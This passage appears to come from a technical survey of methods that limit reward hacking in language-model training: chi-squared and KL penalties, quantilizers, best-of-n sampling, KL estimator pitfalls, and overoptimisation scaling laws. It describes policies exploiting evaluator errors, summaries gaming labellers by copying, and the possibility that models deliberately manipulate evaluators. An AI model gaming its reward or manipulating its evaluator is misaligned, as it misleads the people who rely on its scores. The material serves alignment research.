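A chi-squared penalty is a compromise between a KL penalty and a hard cap on density ratios. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose it for training language models on a fixed set of human comparisons. With their scaling, which includes a factor of one half, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − (β/2) X

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal policy

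π(y) = π0(y) × max(0, (r(y) − t)/β)

where t is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio therefore rises in a straight line with the proxy reward, where under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. Outputs that score below t have zero probability.

In the running example at β = 2, the exploit becomes about 11 times as likely as under the base distribution, so its probability is 0.0011%. The good output's probability rises to 19%, and the expected true utility is 0.37. A KL penalty with the same β made the exploit 18,000 times as likely and gave an expected true utility of −17.6. Lowering β to 0.2 makes the exploit about 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, but the good output then has nearly all the probability and the expected true utility is 1.90. Unlike a quantilizer, this policy responds to the size of the exploit's score, so doubling the score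 would roughly double the exploit's probability.

Huang and colleagues chose this divergence because it measures how far the evaluator's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Suppose the evaluator's root-mean-square error under the base distribution is ε. Then its average absolute error under the policy is at most

ε√(1 + X)

This bound also follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With a chi-squared divergence of 9, the evaluator's error is at most √10, or about 3.2, times ε. A limit on KL divergence gives no such bound. The assumption is stronger than the one behind Taylor's guarantee, because a root-mean-square error weights large errors more heavily than an average does. In the running example, the average hidden cost under the base distribution is 0.001, but the root-mean-square error is 1.

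Their algorithm, χPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO needs no separate reward model because, under a KL penalty, an output's reward equals β log(π/π0) plus a constant. χPO replaces log(π/π0) with π/π0 + log(π/π0), a change to one line of code. A chi-squared penalty alone gives some outputs zero probability, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards. χPO prevents this by adding a KL penalty, which contributes the logarithm.

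χPO's expected shortfall against any comparison policy is on the order of √(C/n), where n is the number of human comparisons and C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the base. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how well the base distribution covers the policy the designers hope to match, whereas for DPO it can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

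In an example from the paper, a safe answer has a base probability of one half and is worth 0.5. Two other answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), so a dataset of n comparisons may well contain neither. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the fitted reward may swap these values. If it does, then with n = 1,000 and β = 0.032, DPO's target policy would give the worthless answer more than 99.9% of the time, and χPO's less than 1%. A larger β would prevent this for DPO, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which DPO does not do well with any β.

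The guarantee has several conditions:

- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards
- true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R
- the model is flexible enough to represent the optimal regularised policy
- the rewards implied by the model's probabilities have a limited range, which the algorithm enforces by clipping

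The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), so it is weak when rewards vary widely. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy the designers want to match, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose β from the data. They also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if people's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

The main test used a language model with about a billion parameters, trained to summarise posts. GPT-4o judged how often this model's summaries beat a baseline.

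| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much harder to ruin with a weak penalty or too much training. Its best result, though, is indistinguishable from DPO's best, given the margins of error. The comparison at equal β also flatters χPO, because its objective includes DPO's KL penalty plus another one, and its policies stayed closer to the base.

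The main drawback of chi-squared regularisation is that it penalises good outputs that are rare. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports controlled tests in which χPO beat DPO, and others in which χPO failed because the best action had a low probability under the base policy. In those cases, χPO discounted the high estimate for that action and chose a worse one. The paper's own algorithm, PEPO, still worked; a version of it for explicit rewards fits several reward estimates instead of one. χPO's failure follows from its design, because any method that uses only the base probability and the score cannot distinguish a rare output that deserves its high score from an exploit.

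Others have extended the approach. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to protect the privacy of people who supplied comparisons and to tolerate corrupted data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds the same combination of KL and chi-squared penalties to a method that learns from numerical ratings as well as comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues apply a chi-squared limit to the states that an agent visits over many steps.

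*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* provides the most direct test on heavy-tailed rewards. It trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model's scores, raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10 with their signs kept. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but makes the extremes far larger. A stronger reward model, not used in training, then scored the results. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off.

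In a second experiment, a policy attacked a reward model by feeding it raw tokens, which can earn high scores for nonsense. The pattern was the same, but here the extreme scores came from the reward model's flaws. Both experiments used β = 1 for every penalty. A Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than the KL divergence of the same policy, so some of the improvement may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

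### Bounded scores

Designers can also remove the heavy tail by bounding the proxy reward. If it lies between 0 and B, then Z is at least 1, so a KL penalty produces a density ratio of at most exp(B/β). The expected hidden cost is therefore at most exp(B/β) times the base distribution's, which is a guarantee like the quantilizer's. Under the chi-squared penalty, the factor is at most 1 + B/β.

With B = 20 and β = 2, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. To bring the KL factor down to 10, the designers would have to raise β to 8.7. In the running example, the good output's probability would then be only 12%, compared with 10% under the base distribution. So a useful KL guarantee requires B to be small relative to β, not just finite.

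Clipping the scores helps if the designers know roughly how high a legitimate score can be. If they clip the exploit's score from 20 to 3 and keep β = 2, its probability falls from 1.8% to about 0.0004%, while the good output keeps its full score of 2. If they clip at 1, they also cut the good output's score from 2 to 1.

Clipping introduces its own error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses have heavy tails. With clipped rewards, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping has caused less trouble in Atari games, where researchers commonly limit each change in the score to between −1 and 1.

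The bound also has to apply to each output's score. If the designers instead pass the policy's average score through a function that levels off, a few enormous scores can still raise the average to where the function flattens. Beyond that point, extra reward barely improves the objective, so training mainly reduces the KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can do that by exploiting the evaluator less often but more extremely, and its true utility falls back to the base distribution's.

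## Best-of-n and other ways to sample from a limited policy

Designers can sample from a limited policy without training a new model by drawing several outputs from the base distribution, scoring them, and using the scores to choose which one to return. With any such method, no output's density ratio can exceed the average number of draws, however wrong the evaluator is. This is because the method can only return an output y that it has drawn, and the chance of drawing y at least once is at most π0(y) times the average number of draws. The bound holds even if the method uses the scores so far to decide when to stop drawing.

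### Sampling from a quantilizer

To sample from a quantilizer for a given prompt, designers can follow three steps:

1. Draw m outputs from the base distribution and score them.
2. Set a threshold at the score of the output ranked qm from the top.
3. Draw new outputs until one reaches the threshold, and return it.

The third step is called rejection sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call it "rewind-and-repeat" in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If the threshold is exact, each draw succeeds with probability q, so the step takes 1/q draws on average, or ten for q = 0.1.

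No other method makes better use of the draws in the third step. A method that takes 1/q draws on average and returns one of them cannot exceed a density ratio of 1/q relative to the base distribution, and the quantilizer is the best policy under that cap.

The threshold is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how many of the m outputs reach it. If j of them do, the true fraction above the threshold typically differs from q by about 1/√j in relative terms, or 10% when 100 outputs out of 1,000 reach it. A threshold that is too high raises the cap by more than one that is too low reduces it, so the cap averaged over calibration samples is m/(j − 1) instead of m/j. For 100 outputs in 1,000, this raises the cap only from 10 to 10.1, but for two outputs in 20 it doubles the cap from 10 to 20. If the threshold is the single best score in the sample, the average is infinite.

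A simpler method avoids this problem by drawing m outputs, keeping the best j, and returning one of those at random. Each output's chance of being returned is at most m/j times its base probability, and there is no threshold to estimate. In the running example, picking from the best 10 of 100 draws gives the good output 88% of the time and an expected true utility of 1.75. An exact quantilizer with the same cap of 10 gets 1.99. The difference comes from samples with fewer than ten good outputs, where ordinary ones fill the rest of the top ten.

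Using one fixed threshold for every prompt is riskier. If the threshold were 3 in the running example, the sampler would reject everything except the exploit, and would return it after a million draws on average. Designers can make this unlikely by limiting the number of draws. If the sampler stops after 100 rejections and returns the last draw, the exploit's probability is at most 0.01%.

### Best-of-n

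Best-of-n draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Its density ratios are at most n, so it has a guarantee like Taylor's. If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is k, best-of-n's is at most nk.

Beirami and colleagues also give the full distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the base scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do. If no two outputs have the same score, then

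π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Best-of-n returns a very rare, top-ranked output y with probability almost exactly nπ0(y), so an exploit of this kind is nearly n times as likely as it is under the base distribution π0.

To find the KL divergence, replace each output with its rank u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. If every individual output is very improbable, the base distribution's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density ratio. The average of log u for the highest rank is −1/n, so

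KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers have treated it as exact. It is exact only in the continuous case, where the same output never comes up twice. If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and a δ of one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats. But if the base has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. Short factual questions are closer to this second case. When Beirami and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

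In the running example, the good output often comes up several times in ten draws, so the formula is well above the true divergence.

| n | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL (nats) | Formula (nats) | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 65.1% | 0.001% | 0.89 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.005% | 2.26 | 2.93 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.31 | 5.91 | 1.02 |
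| 10,000 | 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.36 | 8.21 | −7.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 8.92 | 12.82 | −619 |

True utility peaks when n is about 51. Between n = 50 and n = 10,000, the exploit becomes nearly 200 times as likely and true utility falls from 1.94 to −7.77. The KL divergence rises by only 0.1 nats over the same range, so designers who monitored it would see almost no change.

Whether best-of-n is better than a quantilizer depends on what we hold equal. With ten draws, the output of best-of-10 outranks 91% of the base distribution on average, and the output of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 outranks 95%. But the quantilizer's KL divergence is 2.30 nats, compared with at most 1.40 for best-of-10. Within a limit of 2.30 nats, designers could use best-of-26, whose output outranks 96% on average. Beirami and colleagues likewise conclude that best-of-n gives a better trade-off between reward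 and KL divergence, while rejection sampling gets more reward from the same amount of computing. The quantilizer is the better choice for limiting the risk of a rare disaster, because it makes the disaster at most 10 times as likely, while best-of-26 can make it 26 times as likely.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

Best-of-n was not designed to maximise reward for a given KL divergence, but it comes surprisingly close in practice. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured the gap. They needed to know the most reward that any policy could gain at each divergence, which they derived from the formula for the optimal policy π*. Taking logarithms gives log(π*/π0) = r/β − log Z. If we average this under π* and subtract its average under π0, the Z terms cancel and

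gain in expected reward = β (KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*))

Both sides can be estimated by reweighting samples from the base model, so there is no need to train anything.

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter chat model given prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The best possible curve was estimated from 10,000 samples per prompt. Best-of-n stayed on or near this curve for values of n up to 10,000, while two reinforcement-learning methods fell well below it.

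These results are based on the reward model's own scores, so they measure how efficiently best-of-n raises the proxy reward. A sample of 10,000 outputs would also usually miss anything as rare as the exploit in the running example. With that exploit included, best-of-n is far from the curve. A budget of 2.303 nats allows an expected proxy reward of 4.35, but best-of-1,000 has almost the same divergence and gets only 2.02. This inefficiency is an advantage here, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores and so does not favour the exploit more for scoring 20 instead of 3.

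*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* shows that best-of-n and the optimal KL-limited policy are identical only if the scores have a maximum and their distance below it follows an exponential distribution. The paper also proves that the per-token divergence between the two policies shrinks to zero as outputs get longer. The proof assumes that each token depends only on recent context, that the reward is a sum over neighbouring tokens, and that n grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer would take e^20 draws, or about 485 million.

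### When more samples make the answer worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how the best n depends on the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and R, and the evaluator's root-mean-square error under the base distribution is ε. Compare best-of-n with some good policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base is C − 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most

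RC/n + ε√n

The first term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparison policy's. The second term rises because the search reaches rarer outputs, where the evaluator may be less accurate. The second term follows from the cap on density ratios. If no ratio exceeds n, the policy's chi-squared divergence is at most n − 1, so the evaluator's average error under the policy is at most ε√n.

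The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n does better in general, but a different method could in principle reduce the shortfall to the scale of ε. With ε = 0.001, and again ignoring constants, the shortfall would be 0.001 instead of 0.01. Best-of-n can come close to the best possible result if no output is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the base. This can hold for tasks with right and wrong answers, because a policy that picks at random among the right answers raises all their probabilities by the same factor.

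Their alternative samples from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. That policy's density ratio is max(0, (r(y) − t)/β), so the algorithm draws n outputs and finds the t that makes their average ratio equal to 1. It then accepts each draw with probability proportional to its ratio and returns the first one it accepts. The penalty β controls how far the policy moves from the base, while n affects only how accurately the algorithm samples from that policy. With β fixed, increasing n cannot push the shortfall above a certain bound. The ideal β depends on ε and C, which designers usually don't know.

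Huang and colleagues tested both methods with n = 8,192 on several language models. The results below for Mistral-7B are relative changes from the base model's accuracy. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
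| GEMMA-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random, and the chi-squared method prevented this. With ARMO-RM, the largest, best-of-n did better on average. Huang and colleagues also gave the chi-squared method an advantage by choosing the best β for each case while keeping n at 8,192 for best-of-n. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally. So the main benefit of the chi-squared method is that designers can use a large n without knowing in advance where best-of-n would start to fail.

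Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead try to find the best n. They call it the hacking threshold, because beyond it the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. They present a theorem that the expected true reward either is monotone in n or has exactly one turning point, which would make the threshold easy to find.

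The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the 90% of outputs with the lowest proxy reward, 2 for nearly all the rest, 0 for the top one in a thousand, and 2 again for the top one in a million. The expected true reward is then 0.2 at n = 1, 1.89 at n = 50, 0.02 at n = 10,000 and almost 2 at n = 10 million. The theorem does hold if the true reward itself rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases.

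The HedgeTune algorithm looks for the threshold using outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. In the running example, it would need to find a value near 51. But a labelled sample of 100,000 outputs would usually contain no instance of the exploit, so the true reward would appear to keep rising with n. The method works for errors common enough to appear in the labelled data.

### Sampling from the tilted policy

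Designers can also sample exactly from π*, the optimal policy under a KL penalty, if they know that no reward exceeds some bound B. They draw outputs from the base distribution and accept each output y with probability exp((r(y) − B)/β). This method is slow, taking about 18,400 draws on average for each accepted output in the running example with β = 2, compared with about 11 for the chi-squared policy at the same β.

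*Soft best-of-n* approximates π* with less computation. It draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)/β). The method becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero, and its output distribution approaches π* as n grows with β fixed.

With few draws, the approximation can be much safer than π*. At β = 2, soft best-of-10 has a true utility of 0.41, compared with −17.6 for π*, because it seldom draws the exploit and so produces it only 0.001% of the time. More draws make the policy worse by bringing it closer to π*, and with 22,000 draws the exploit's probability reaches about 1%.

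*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base is never higher than that of π*. It also gives an upper bound on soft best-of-n's divergence, which designers can estimate from the scores alone by averaging log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities over many sets of n draws. This bound exceeds the divergence of π* by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats.

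Khalaf and colleagues propose another approximation, best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-n with a random n. Here n is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so there is always at least one sample. When the proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same expected reward. Designers can give any scores this distribution by converting them to ranks, but this changes the target policy. For example, an exploit that scores 20 would have a rank of almost 1, barely above the good output's.

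### The cost of a small q

A quantilizer with q = 0.001 needs 1,000 draws for each answer. Setting the threshold accurately takes far more, because getting 100 outputs above the threshold takes a calibration sample of 100,000, and each new prompt needs its own sample. But the need for so many draws limits the harm, since designers who can take only 1,000 draws per answer cannot make any output more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

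Some methods that use less compute lose this protection. Blockwise best-of-n writes an answer in pieces, choosing the best of several candidates for each piece. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller. But the finished answer is assembled from separately chosen pieces instead of being drawn whole from the base, so the density ratios of the pieces multiply. With 20 pieces and four candidates for each, the method generates only as much text as four full answers, but the density ratio could reach 4^20, or about a trillion.

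Another way to save computing is to train a model on the selected outputs, so that one draw gives a similar output. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs. For a quantilizer, ordinary training barely penalises the errors that matter most. Training raises the probability the model gives to the examples, which limits the forward KL divergence. If a trained model imitates the quantilizer perfectly 99% of the time and produces the exploit the other 1%, its training loss is only about 0.01 nats worse than a perfect copy's, but it produces the exploit 10,000 times as often as the base does.

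If the designers can still calculate probabilities under the base model, they can restore most of the guarantee. Writing π_s for the trained model, they accept each of its outputs with probability

min(1, π0(y)/(q π_s(y)))

and draw again if they reject it. If they accept a fraction a of outputs overall, no density ratio exceeds 1/(qa). With q = 0.1, they would reject the exploit 99.9% of the time, which brings its probability back down from 1% to about 0.001%. They would accept about 99% of the model's outputs, so the check would add very few extra draws.

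## KL penalties in language-model training

Sampling methods leave the base model unchanged and need extra draws for every answer. Training with a KL penalty changes the model in advance, so it needs only one draw per answer. But developers cannot compute the optimal policy π* for a language model. They approximate it through many small updates based on samples, and the resulting policy depends on how they estimate the divergence, where they put the penalty in the code and when they stop training.

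### One training step

Developers usually start with a model that can already do the task passably, often because they have trained it on human demonstrations. They keep a frozen copy, the *reference model*, which serves as the base distribution π0. A second copy is the policy, and each training step changes it as follows:

1. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, or a program that checks answers, scores each finished answer.
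3. Both models process the answer, which gives two probabilities for every token in it.
4. The code takes the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, multiplies it by β and subtracts the result from that token's reward. The last token also receives the answer's score.
5. The update makes a token more likely if the total reward from that point on was better than a baseline, and less likely if it was worse. The difference is the token's *advantage*.

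Here is an answer of three tokens with a score of 1.5 and β = 0.1.

| Token | Probability under policy | Probability under reference | Log ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | −0.069 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 |

The second token gets a small bonus because the policy now produces it less often than the reference model does. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratios add up to log(π(y)/π0(y)), which is 0.470 here. The modified reward for the whole answer is therefore 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.470 = 1.453, and the average of this modified reward is the KL-penalised objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt as a baseline. If that average were 1, training would make this answer more likely.

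Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 in this way at OpenAI. They give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and keeps the text coherent and on topic, which their labellers didn't assess because they judged only style. Without the penalty, a model trained to write positive text produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

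An accident in the same project showed that fluent text can still be terrible. A bug reversed the reward, but the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

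The penalty also did little to prevent an error that involved ordinary behaviour. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to write summaries, the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, possibly because they used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on human-written summaries cut the copying to 6% and 30%, but the rewritten summaries were often inaccurate, while the copied ones had mostly been accurate.

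### Choosing β

Developers can fix β in advance or adjust it during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and updated β after each batch:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β(1 + 0.1e)

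If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Doubling β would take 35 such updates. Adjusting β this way turns the penalty into an approximate KL budget. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 when training for positive sentiment.

Published fixed values of the KL coefficient are mostly small. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) mostly used 0.02, chosen "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a divergence the researchers considered reasonable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, were poor at both 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

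At such values, the optimal policy may be much further from the base model than a training run ever gets. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 under the base model. If those rewards were exactly normal, the optimum would lie 1/(2β²) nats from the base, which is about 560 nats at β = 0.03. Putting the optimum at 10 nats would take β = 0.22. Real scores don't follow a normal curve that far, so 560 nats is not a prediction, but it suggests that with a small β, the length of the run may determine the final distance as much as the penalty does.

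### Errors in the penalty itself

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible text, so developers estimate it from the answers they have sampled. There are three common estimates, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to a blog post by John Schulman. For a token with probability π under the policy and π0 under the reference model, they are

k1 = log(π/π0)

k2 = ½ (log(π/π0))²

k3 = π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π)

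For the first token in the table, k1, k2 and k3 are 0.693, 0.240 and 0.193. The average of k1 is the true divergence, but individual values vary a lot and can be negative. k2 varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 is never negative, and its average is the true divergence because π0/π averages 1 over the policy's own samples.

To train a model, though, developers need the gradient of the divergence, which is how it changes with the weights. A good estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient, because changing the weights alters both the log ratio of each answer and how often the policy writes that answer. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that software which differentiates the estimate directly, as part of the training loss, accounts only for the first effect. For k1, that effect averages exactly zero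 because probabilities must sum to 1, so including k1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient without penalising divergence.

Subtracting k1 from the reward, as in the training step above, gives the right gradient. The code treats the log ratio as a constant during that update, and the rule for raising and lowering probabilities accounts for how often the policy writes each answer.

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on school competition mathematics, using several values of β.

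| Estimate and position | Average effect of the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Limits KL(π‖π0) as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No limit, only noise | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Adds a push away from the base | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Limits the forward KL at each token | Stable |

k3 fails in the reward because it can push the policy further from the reference model. Suppose a token's probability has fallen to 0.01 under the policy but is 0.5 under the reference model. The penalty should make this token more common. k1 is −3.9, so subtracting it from the reward gives the token a bonus. k3 is 50 − 1 − 3.9, or about 45, so subtracting it lowers the reward for producing the token and makes it rarer still.

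Putting k3 in the loss is common because GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does it. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, scores several answers to each prompt against one another. Tang and Munos prove that, for a single choice, putting k3 in the loss leads to the optimal policy for the forward penalty, KL(π0‖π), which limits exploits poorly. The correspondence is looser for text, because the code applies the forward divergence one token at a time along answers sampled from the policy. Still, code that appears to contain the standard penalty may protect much less against rare outputs.

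The gradient of k2 in the loss is correct when the model makes a single choice, even though k2 is a biased estimate. For text, the gradient is incomplete. An ordinary opening token may lead to a continuation that the reference model would almost never produce, but a loss that handles each token separately doesn't penalise the opening token for this. Tang and Munos describe correcting this by penalising each token for its own log ratio and those of all later tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a hybrid that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. This gradient also becomes biased when an older version of the policy generated the answers.

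In Shah and colleagues' tests at β = 0.05, models trained with k1 in the reward were more accurate than those trained with k3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on university-level science, which was not in the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Both versions did better with a smaller β, so one possible reason is that the two penalties restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β.

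### The separate limit on each update

Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has a limit of its own. It compares the policy with the recent version that wrote the current batch of answers. Write s for a token's new probability divided by its probability under that recent version, and A for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(sA, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

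where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain from that batch.

Clipping prevents sudden changes, but it doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model, because each batch begins from the latest policy. If a token's probability rose by 20% per batch, it could go from one in a million to one half in 72 batches. The KL penalty always measures distance from the frozen starting model. The GRPO objective, as set out in *BFS-PO* (2026), contains both the clipping and the penalty, so removing the penalty leaves the clipping in place.

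### The same penalty in direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the same objective, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. It treats β log(π/π0) as an answer's reward, so β still sets the strength of the penalty. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(a)/π0(a)) − β log(π(b)/π0(b)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If people prefer a to b 90% of the time, the expression in brackets should be log 9, or 2.2. At β = 0.1, the log ratio for a must then exceed the one for b by 22 nats. And if the data contain only one comparison for a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β. So DPO, too, depends on when the developers stop.

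### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 study remains the standard measurement of what happens as a policy moves away from its base. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and tracked the gold score.

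The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the gold score of the starting model to zero, they fitted

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy model and the method. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain has gone by d = a/b, at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain has gone at e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to the start.

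Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but the two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise. They also warn that a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget, as the exploit does in the running example.

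Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping an unpenalised run early would. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so stopping halfway would leave about a quarter of the divergence. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They caution that their finding about the penalty could be sensitive to their training settings, and that PPO's own limit on each update was active throughout.

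Developers can't locate the peak from a penalty or early stopping alone. In the experiment, Gao and colleagues located it using the gold model. In ordinary training, developers need fresh human judgements or some other check that the policy hasn't been optimised against. They can also use fresh judgements to train a new reward model. If the fitted formula held in every round, covering the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

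*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. So the rise and fall in the score does not depend on a separate reward model.

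These curves describe fairly weak policies and common errors. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to deliberately manipulate an evaluator, and they advise against extrapolating to models that can. A smooth curve also does not rule out heavy-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL limit may give no protection against those.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

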